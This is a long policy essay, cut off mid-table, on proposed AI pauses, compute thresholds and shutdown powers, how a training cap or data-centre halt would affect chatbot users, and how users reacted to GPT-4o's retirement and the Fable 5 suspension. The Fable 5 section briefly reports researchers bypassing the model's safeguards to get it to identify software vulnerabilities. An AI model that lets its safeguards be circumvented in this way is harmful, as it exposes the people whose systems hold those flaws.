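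The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Like the American laws, the act does not limit how much compute developers can use for training.

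### Powers over models already released

The EU also has the strongest power over existing chatbots. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power.

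The original version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. It defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, so the ban could plausibly have covered a chatbot already on sale. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

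Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and the injunctions and cuts the largest fines to a tenth of their original size. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

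In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this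 Summer*, 2026).

Section 8 of the bill goes beyond disclosure and allows emergency restrictions where there is an imminent risk of catastrophe, with limited court review, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X. Such an order could presumably apply to a chatbot that millions of people use. The power seems narrow, though. Fathom (2026), the governance nonprofit, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let the government push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

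The bill could also delay new models without forbidding any. Companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Amuse on X imagines a bridge-inspection system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, and concludes that "the shortage does the work a ban would have done." This could happen to AI only if developers had to wait for the verifier before releasing a model, which continuing assessment doesn't necessarily require. Delay is more likely if the government itself reviews the most advanced models instead, as Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer prefers.

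Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down the systems it covers (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). This shutdown ability would not affect users unless someone used it, but it would make an emergency order easier to carry out. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

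### Pauses and training limits

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not on AI development in general. It urged labs to use the time to make existing systems safer and more accurate, so GPT-4 might have improved during the pause. The letter gave no FLOP figure for the limit. No major lab stopped training because of it, and today's leading models have long since passed GPT-4.

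The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. No chatbot on sale clearly meets that definition, so existing products would stay. It is less clear which of their replacements the ban would cover, because the statement has no compute threshold or other test for when a project counts as developing superintelligence. A lab and a regulator could disagree about whether a new model is a better assistant or a step towards superintelligence.

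PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international treaty that would forbid training general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their developers can show that they are safe. "More powerful" includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The group also wants an international agency to test new models for dangerous capabilities and approve them before release. The plan is aimed at future models, but it would be odd for the agency to leave existing chatbots on sale if it tested them and found a dangerous capability, so it is uncertain whether the proposal would forbid any of them.

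The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, turns a raw model into a usable product. Governments would also track AI chips, monitor large clusters of them, and outlaw some research into more efficient training methods.

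Even so, the drafters wanted people to keep the AI they have. They describe the agreement as preserving access to "current, safe AI applications", though the word "safe" leaves room for exceptions. Data centres could still be used to answer users' questions under supervision. The strictest of these training limits leaves inference largely unrestricted because its drafters worry about what the next generation of models might do.

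### Pacing and the data-centre moratorium

The labs' own proposals would affect users the least. The joint statement of July 2026 would not itself slow anything. Under the pacing in Amodei's September essay, users would get upgrades later, but labs could keep running existing models and fine-tune them.

Amodei's later proposal for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would restrict how labs use AI to build AI. Part of that idea may reach Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build new models largely without people) and have it audited. An audit is much weaker than a speed limit, and no bill described so far includes such a limit.

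A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of data centres and restrict chip exports. In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht treats the bill as a version of a pause, since frontier training depends on new data centres. Leicht, a critic, expects a construction ban to crash the AI market. Existing data centres could keep running existing chatbots, so the bill would not forbid anything users now do. But training and inference use much of the same equipment, and if demand kept growing while capacity did not, chatbots could become slower or more expensive.

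Leicht reports that moderate Democrats, the side of the party that includes Senators John Fetterman and Mark Warner, rejected the bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Republican Senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy for the bill, but that did not change its prospects.

### One chatbot under three limits

The proposals use three thresholds for training compute: 10²⁶ FLOP in the American laws, 10²⁵ in the EU's act and PauseAI's plan, and 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft. A chatbot whose model took 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, about what the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4, would be above the two lower thresholds. Only PauseAI and MIRI use theirs to restrict training, but any of the three could be used to ban new training above it or the operation of models that exceed it.

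| Limit | Ban on new training | Ban on operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Chatbot keeps running. A replacement can use up to five times as much computing power. | Chatbot keeps running. |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Chatbot keeps running. A replacement can use at most half as much. | Chatbot must shut down. A substitute can use at most half as much. |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Chatbot keeps running. A replacement can use at most a twentieth as much. | Chatbot must shut down. A substitute can use at most a twentieth as much. |

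Whatever the limit, a ban on new training would leave existing chatbots running, whereas a ban on operation would shut down a GPT-4-sized chatbot if the limit were below 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Under a training ban with a limit that low, a developer could keep running a GPT-4-sized model but could not retrain it from scratch. PauseAI's plan would have this effect, although it aims to stop models more powerful than GPT-4.

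The 10²⁶ FLOP limit looks generous only because the example chatbot is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the American threshold became a ban on operating models above it, it would shut down Grok 4 and perhaps most of the newest models, but not the older ones.

Whether a rule restricts fine-tuning depends on how it counts training. The American laws add the computing power used for later fine-tuning to the original total. The example chatbot could therefore be fine-tuned with another 8×10²⁵ FLOP, four times what it took to build, before it crossed 10²⁶ and its developer had to start publishing reports. If a 10²⁵ training ban counted the same way, the chatbot would already be over the limit, so any further training would break the rule. Its developer could keep running it but could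 not retrain it to fix a dangerous flaw, a result safety campaigners would not want.

A rule could avoid this in two ways. It could count only the new computation, which would let the developer use up to 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what the original training took, on each round of changes. Or it could set a separate allowance, as MIRI's draft does. The draft allows 10²³ FLOP, a two-hundredth of what the chatbot took to train. That is enough for modest corrections but probably not for making an old model feel new.

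A cap on training also becomes less restrictive over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could match the example chatbot after eight months, and one limited to 10²⁴ could match it in just under three years. After that, replacements could surpass it. Products would stop improving permanently only if governments also restricted research into training methods, which is why MIRI's researchers included that restriction. It would be the hardest restriction to enforce, since research needs far less equipment than training.

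### How far the reply holds

| Proposal | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | What it forbids | Effect on released models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Missing or misleading disclosure | None, apart from reports on major changes |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Missing or misleading disclosure; operating without a filing | None if the developer files |
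| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027; main duties from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Missing or misleading disclosure; skipping the annual audit | None, apart from reports on major changes |
| EU AI Act | Law, in force | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Failing to evaluate models and reduce risks | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Avoiding disclosure or outside review | Emergency restrictions possible |
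| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Certain developers | Having no means of shutdown | None until someone uses the switch |
| Data-centre moratorium | Bill | New construction | Building data centres | Keep running; capacity limits replacements |
| 2023 letter | Lapsed appeal | More powerful than GPT-4 | Training for six months | Keep running; fine-tuning encouraged |
| Superintelligence Statement | Appeal | Superintelligence | Developing it | Keep running; limit on replacements unclear |
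| PauseAI's plan | Proposal | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or GPT-4's abilities | Training without proof of safety | Probably keep running; replacements need approval |
| MIRI's draft | Proposal | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Training above either limit | Keep running; only light fine-tuning; weaker replacements |
| Labs' pacing proposals | Voluntary | No fixed trigger | Nothing by law | Keep running; later replacements |

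The claim that a proposal "leaves products alone" is true of nearly all of them if it means that today's chatbots keep running. None of the twelve would clearly order a working chatbot off the market on the day the proposal took effect. The exceptions are the EU's act and the FRONTIER Act, which include powers that officials might later use against existing chatbots, and PauseAI's approval system, if it covered existing models.

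The claim is weaker for fine-tuning, which MIRI's draft would restrict and a badly drafted compute threshold could stop altogether. It is false for replacement models, because the last five rows of the table, apart from the lapsed letter, are proposals to delay or prevent better models, and the data-centre moratorium would have the same effect. Advocates of a slowdown can promise that people will keep their current chatbots, but not that they will get the ones they would otherwise have had in two years.

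The measures users would lose the most under are the furthest from becoming law. Legislators have passed disclosure rules, but the training limits exist only as proposals on campaigners' and researchers' websites. As of 2 December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over the past year, the federal government tried to override state AI laws mainly through executive action rather than legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so the state laws stand for now.

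Leicht gives a reason to doubt that the careful versions would survive political bargaining. He argues that a pause could pass only with the votes of people who are angry about jobs, wealth, energy use and technology companies in general, and that safety advocates would be among the weakest members of that coalition. They might win "deployment frictions" but lose the restrictions on what labs develop internally. That would reverse the usual safety proposal, because the burden would fall on users while the riskiest work continued inside the labs.

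So far, lawmakers in both New York and California have started with limits on releasing dangerous models and settled for disclosure requirements. But they were negotiating with governors who were wary of burdening the industry, and a serious accident involving a chatbot already on sale could make withdrawing it the obvious demand.

Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month. That text will determine whether the revision broadens, narrows or removes the emergency power in section 8.

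## What chatbot users would notice under a slowdown

A rule that leaves today's chatbots running could still make them slower, less available or out of date, partly because training and inference compete for the same chips.

Suppose that in January 2027 governments adopt one of two worldwide policies for two years. One caps new training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the American laws. The other stops anyone from building or expanding a data centre. The building halt would probably affect more chatbot users, even though the cap sounds worse for them.

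### Later and missing upgrades

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 only four months later, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). At that pace, users would miss about six upgrades in a two-year gap.

Chatbots could still improve under a cap, because developers could fine-tune their models, add features and train new models below the limit. If training kept getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, after about 19 months a model trained at the limit would match one trained with as much computing power as Grok 4. Users would therefore wait about that long for a better model, or longer if today's best models took more computing power than Grok 4 did.

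During a slowdown, developers could still get better answers by letting existing models work longer on each question, which uses more computing power each time. The philosopher Toby Ord expects such costs to persist, while Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. If Ord is right, upgrades would mostly be slow, expensive modes for subscribers, and free users would see little change.

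Under a building halt, labs could keep training on the chips they have, so chatbot upgrades would continue. But each large training run would use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

### Usage limits and queues

Chatbot companies already ration use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. But Anthropic has cut its users' quotas at peak hours, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

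A training cap could ease the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Moving all of the research half to users would roughly double its capacity to serve them, which would cover the growing gap between supply and demand for about eight months.

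The real gain would be much smaller. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, and many experiments could continue under a cap. Anthropic might have more to redirect, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says most of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing went to research and training. Either way, a cap would loosen usage limits a little, and demand might also grow more slowly without new models to attract users.

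A halt to building new computing capacity would tighten usage limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably came from better software and from chips better suited to the work. If only that part of the growth continued, capacity would roughly triple in two years instead of growing about 21-fold, leaving users with about a seventh of the capacity they would otherwise have had.

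Companies could recover some of the loss by replacing old chips. Epoch AI's power figures imply that Nvidia's GB200 chip does about three-quarters more computing than the older H100 on the same electricity. Even if every existing chip were an H100 and operators replaced them all with GB200s, capacity would reach only about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Labs could also outbid other customers for computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

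Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to ordinary-length requests, but only 500 million if every request came with 128,000 tokens of material to read. Agents that work through long documents or large programs therefore use far more capacity than a request for a recipe, and their users would probably hit the limits first in a shortage.

A company short of chips might still choose to keep serving its agent customers and cut back service for everyone else. OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving free users in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. It had between 400 million and 900 million weekly users that year, so it spent about $4 to $10 on each. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would pay for at least 30 free users for a year. Serving free users costs little, but it also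 brings in little revenue.

### Prices

Most chatbot subscriptions have kept the same nominal price, while companies have added more expensive tiers, such as OpenAI's $200 plan alongside its $20 one. In a shortage, subscribers would be more likely to get lower usage limits for the same price than to see a price rise.

Under those fixed subscriptions, the cost of an answer of a given quality has been falling rapidly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, a rate at which a task that costs a dollar today would cost under eight cents in a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across tests, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest declines were too recent to rely on.

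Much of this saving comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about as high on Epoch AI's capabilities index as GPT-5 did in August 2025. Moonshot charges $4 for a million tokens of output, less than a seventh of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model from April 2026. Part of that difference is profit margin, but Epoch AI also guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller.

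A cap that still allowed small models would therefore let prices keep falling, at least until small models caught up with today's best. Under a ban on all training, only cheaper chips and better software for running models could lower prices further.

Investors might also have been subsidising these prices, in which case a loss of confidence could push them back up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) offers some reassurance, arguing that the falling cost of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is more likely to reflect technical innovation than purely economic changes.

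### Ageing knowledge

A model learns about the world from training data that stops at some date, and developers usually move that date forward when they train a new model. GPT-5.2, for example, had a later cutoff than GPT-5. A model trained on data up to the middle of 2026 and still in use in January 2029 would have to look up who won the 2028 presidential election.

Most chatbots can search the web, which solves much of the problem of outdated answers, and fine-tuning or a smaller new model can add recent facts. The remaining errors would come from chatbots failing to search when they needed to. A programmer might get code for an outdated version of a tool, or a pensioner last year's tax allowance. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information but only 13% used them for news, so most people would run into outdated answers only occasionally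 and would probably blame the chatbot for them.

A building halt would barely affect knowledge, since labs could keep replacing their models.

### Investment

A training cap could damage the companies that run the chatbots. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned infrastructure that costs the largest labs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. The labs therefore need outside investors, many of whom are paying for future models.

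Companies could probably keep their chatbots running without new models. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products, before research costs and Microsoft's share of revenue. A cap on new models might even help companies recover their research spending, because frontier models are "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" that rivals soon overtake. In four months, GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it earned about $2 billion after the cost of serving users, while OpenAI had spent perhaps $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. If the same products had stayed competitive for two years, they would have earned about $12 billion at that rate.

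Competition would probably reduce that sum. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that a company whose models stayed at a fixed level of ability would struggle to keep a market advantage. Under a cap, free models could come close to the paid ones and stay there, which would benefit customers at the labs' expense. Labs might respond with more advertising, which Sevilla's team thought could bring OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users.

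A building halt would do more harm to investment. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $770 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of total growth. Leicht's prediction of a market crash may be too confident, but a halt would remove much of this spending. Some people would notice the effects on their jobs or pensions before they noticed any change in their chatbot, and they would have little doubt that the halt was the cause.

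### Two years under each policy

| What changes | Training cap at 10²⁶ FLOP | Halt to data-centre building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrades | First one missed after about four months; better replacements after about 19 months or more | Continue, but compete with users for chips |
| Usage limits | Slightly looser at first | Tighter within months, probably for agents first |
| Cost of a simple question | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly |
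| Knowledge | Occasional stale answers, mostly in the second year | Little change |
| Investment | Falls, though existing products could pay their way | Falls sharply, with effects on the wider economy |

Someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT a few times a week for recipes and awkward emails would probably notice nothing in the first year of the training cap. In the second year, she might get an odd answer about a recent event. Under the building halt, she might see a lower daily limit or more advertisements within a year, and OpenAI might quietly move her to a smaller model. But small models improve so quickly that her answers could still get better.

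A freelancer who runs an agent all day, the kind of user the third premise describes, would notice both policies. He follows new releases, so he would know that the cap was keeping him from getting a more capable agent. The building halt would reduce how much work his current agent could do each day, perhaps within months, while his competitors at large firms paid for priority.

Users could not easily trace a usage limit to the policy. Limits were tightening in 2026 without any slowdown, and the companies had commercial explanations for them. *The Compute Crunch*, by the newsletter writer Ojha, reports that in April a leaked OpenAI memo attributed throttling at Anthropic to its failure to buy enough computing power. OpenAI itself shelved its video generator Sora, partly to free up capacity. During a halt, though, companies would have good reason to tell customers that the government was responsible,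 and they could do so in the app itself.

The building halt also slows frontier models less than a cap does for the same inconvenience to users, because labs could protect their training runs and let users absorb the shortage. A cap restricts the largest runs and leaves capacity for users.

### Upgrades that people already count on

This comparison leaves out that people judge what they get against what they expected, so they can mind missing an upgrade they never had. An employee whose promised raise falls through earns as much as before and still feels cheated. A ChatGPT subscriber has paid the same $20 a month while the model improved several times, so she can reasonably regard improvement as part of what she is buying. She may also have planned around it, by taking on clients whose work she expects the next version to handle.

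Some of the improvements a slowdown would delay also matter more than convenience. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. If the next model would have made fewer mistakes about their symptoms, a delay would leave them worse off, whether or not they ever find out.

Most people use chatbots for things that current models already do. In the message study that Demsas summarises, people mostly wanted everyday help, and they were using models from before GPT-5, which were much weaker than today's. Pew found similar uses, with 25% of adults using chatbots for fun and 20% for diet and fitness information.

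This evidence is partly circular, because people stop asking for things that a chatbot does badly. Someone who tried to plan a complicated trip in 2024 and got nonsense wouldn't show up in the data as waiting for a better model. Users have asked for more kinds of help as models improved, and they would presumably keep doing so if models kept improving. But people don't depend on a chatbot for tasks they have never given it, so missing those improvements might disappoint them but wouldn't disrupt what they already do.

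In a Pew survey, 2% of adults said AI was advancing too slowly. This is evidence against the objection that many people feel entitled to faster progress, but only moderate evidence, because new models were arriving every few months at the time. People who expected upgrades were getting them and had no reason to complain.

Most people seem to stay with a familiar product and use whatever model comes with it. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the model underlying GPT-5 within three months. If ordinary users followed the best model, many should have left ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT use was still growing in February 2026, when Pew Research Center found that 24% of adults used Gemini, about half as many as used ChatGPT. This evidence is rough, because some people use both and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by then.

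By contrast, programmers who rely on coding agents would notice a missing upgrade almost immediately. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI, though adoption is probably slower elsewhere because those researchers don't pay for the agents themselves. These programmers are a small part of the public. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers at about 30 million worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI daily. That makes roughly 14 million people, equal to a little over 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

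## How users reacted when models were withdrawn or withheld

Companies have withdrawn well-liked chatbot models more than once, and in June 2026 the US government forced a new one offline. These events show how people react to losing a chatbot, which a poll about a hypothetical pause can't. Both the size and the target of each protest matter, since someone can be furious with OpenAI and still want frontier AI to slow down.

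### GPT-4o and the #keep4o campaign

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours, many on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model. Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

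Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work, and 6% did both. One user mourned a companion called Rui, who they believed could not exist on any other model. A creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". More than half of the posts matched none of Lai's categories, so the two-to-one ratio of attachment to practical dependence is more informative than the percentages.

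Functional reliance is much more common than emotional attachment among chatbot users, yet attachment dominated this protest. This is probably because people who used GPT-4o for work could complain and switch to GPT-5, while attached users had lost the specific model they wanted.

Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among posts that called the change forced or imposed, the share was 52%, though there were only 31 such posts. Lai found no such link between mentioning a loss of choice and expressing grief or betrayal. Taking away the choice seems to have given people a grievance they could present as a matter of principle.

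The dispute continued after GPT-4o came back. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI had also presented GPT-5's lower rate of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement, so the company wanted to reduce part of what the campaigners were trying to get back.

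On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so that was at most about 900,000 people on a given day. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so its share among subscribers was higher. If one user in twelve paid, as in December, about 1.2% of subscribers still chose it each day. Including subscribers who used it only once a week would raise that figure, but most managed without it less than six months after OpenAI restored it.

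The retirement set off a larger wave of protest, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. Some users with disabilities or chronic illness described the model as an accessibility aid, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. That is about seven accounts per million weekly ChatGPT users. The real number of protesters was higher, because the count leaves out replies, deleted posts and every platform except X.

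Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its manner or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% cited personalised help or a history of working together. These figures are provisional. So far Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, with one human reader, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands this way.

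In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted it to restore or keep the model. None of Wu's named categories of demand concerns the pace of AI development. These users lost a model they liked when a newer one arrived, and a pause on training might have let them keep it for longer. The best-documented protest by chatbot users therefore doesn't support the idea that dependent users want faster progress.

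In about 21% of the posts with a demand, users objected to changes in how the model behaved, a category that includes safety measures such as the switching Turley described. A regulation requiring such measures on existing chatbots could anger the same people, even if it left every model running.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model for its Claude chatbot, on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. PBS called the move unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

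Amazon researchers had prompted the order by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to PBS. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own tests had found the same vulnerabilities with older and weaker models. It also said a new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

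The main organised protest came from people who work in computer security. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director on 14 June. Within days, 126 people had signed it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, according to SC Media. The signatories argued that defenders needed such models to find flaws before attackers did. They also wanted any restriction to be based on scientific evidence and a fair, transparent process.

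That complaint concerned one order, and the people who made it did not reject government control of AI. The security group AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, similarly called for a legal process through which the government could block unsafe models. The letter also had critics within the profession. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, pointed out that most defenders would still lack access to Mythos's full abilities even if the government agreed to the letter's request.

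Ordinary users seem to have been much quieter. A Change.org petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), appears to have drawn 49 signatures. Its text described "hundreds of millions of legitimate users who depend on" the suspended models and closely followed the wording of Anthropic's statement. Larger petitions may have existed elsewhere, but this one suggests that a company's account of a government order doesn't automatically lead its customers to campaign.

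Some customers may have left. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that people who had upgraded their Claude plan between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, but it is unclear how many did. Others had a reason to spread their risk, and the law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. If enough professional users follow that advice, the next withdrawal will hurt them less.

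Polls showed no obvious backlash against regulation either. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 US adults on 13–15 June, immediately after the order, and 68% said the government needed to regulate AI, while 13% said it did not. The question didn't mention Fable 5, which many respondents had probably never heard of.

All this is only weak evidence against the argument about dependence, because people had used Fable 5 for only three days. That is too little time to come to rely on a model, although professionals can recognise a tool they want that quickly.

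Anthropic's own subscribers complained a few weeks later. When Fable 5 returned, the company gave them a week's notice that subscriptions would include it only until 7 July, after which they would have to pay by use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that the company extended access to 12 July after a backlash online. According to The Decoder, on 20 July Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans, at reduced limits, and gave subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan a one-time credit of $100, after which they had to pay by use.

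Competition may have mattered more than the complaints. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Willison (2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made Anthropic's original plan unworkable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to free up computing power. If it did, customers' insistence on keeping a current model would have slowed work on the next one.

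### When companies held something back

OpenAI's decisions in the late summer and autumn of 2026, by contrast, concerned models the public didn't yet have. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

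If disappointed expectations were enough to make users rebel, these decisions should have done so, especially among programmers waiting for a better coding agent. It remains unclear how ChatGPT's users reacted, so these events can't confirm that people tolerate going without something they never had. OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users by December, which makes mass cancellations unlikely, but new subscribers could have offset a substantial number of them.

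A case from June shows that people will protest when a company withholds something they never had. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company had backed down by the next day, Fortune (2026) reported. The model was new, so nobody had lost an ability they were used to, but they had expected the full product.

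This restriction was also closer to a slowdown than the others, since limiting the use of AI in AI research is one way to slow the next model's development. The people who objected were mostly those whose own work it would have slowed. Secrecy probably made the reaction worse, so an open rule with the same effect might have caused less anger, though perhaps not among these researchers.

### Taking away and not giving

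| Event | How long users had had it | Recorded protest | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
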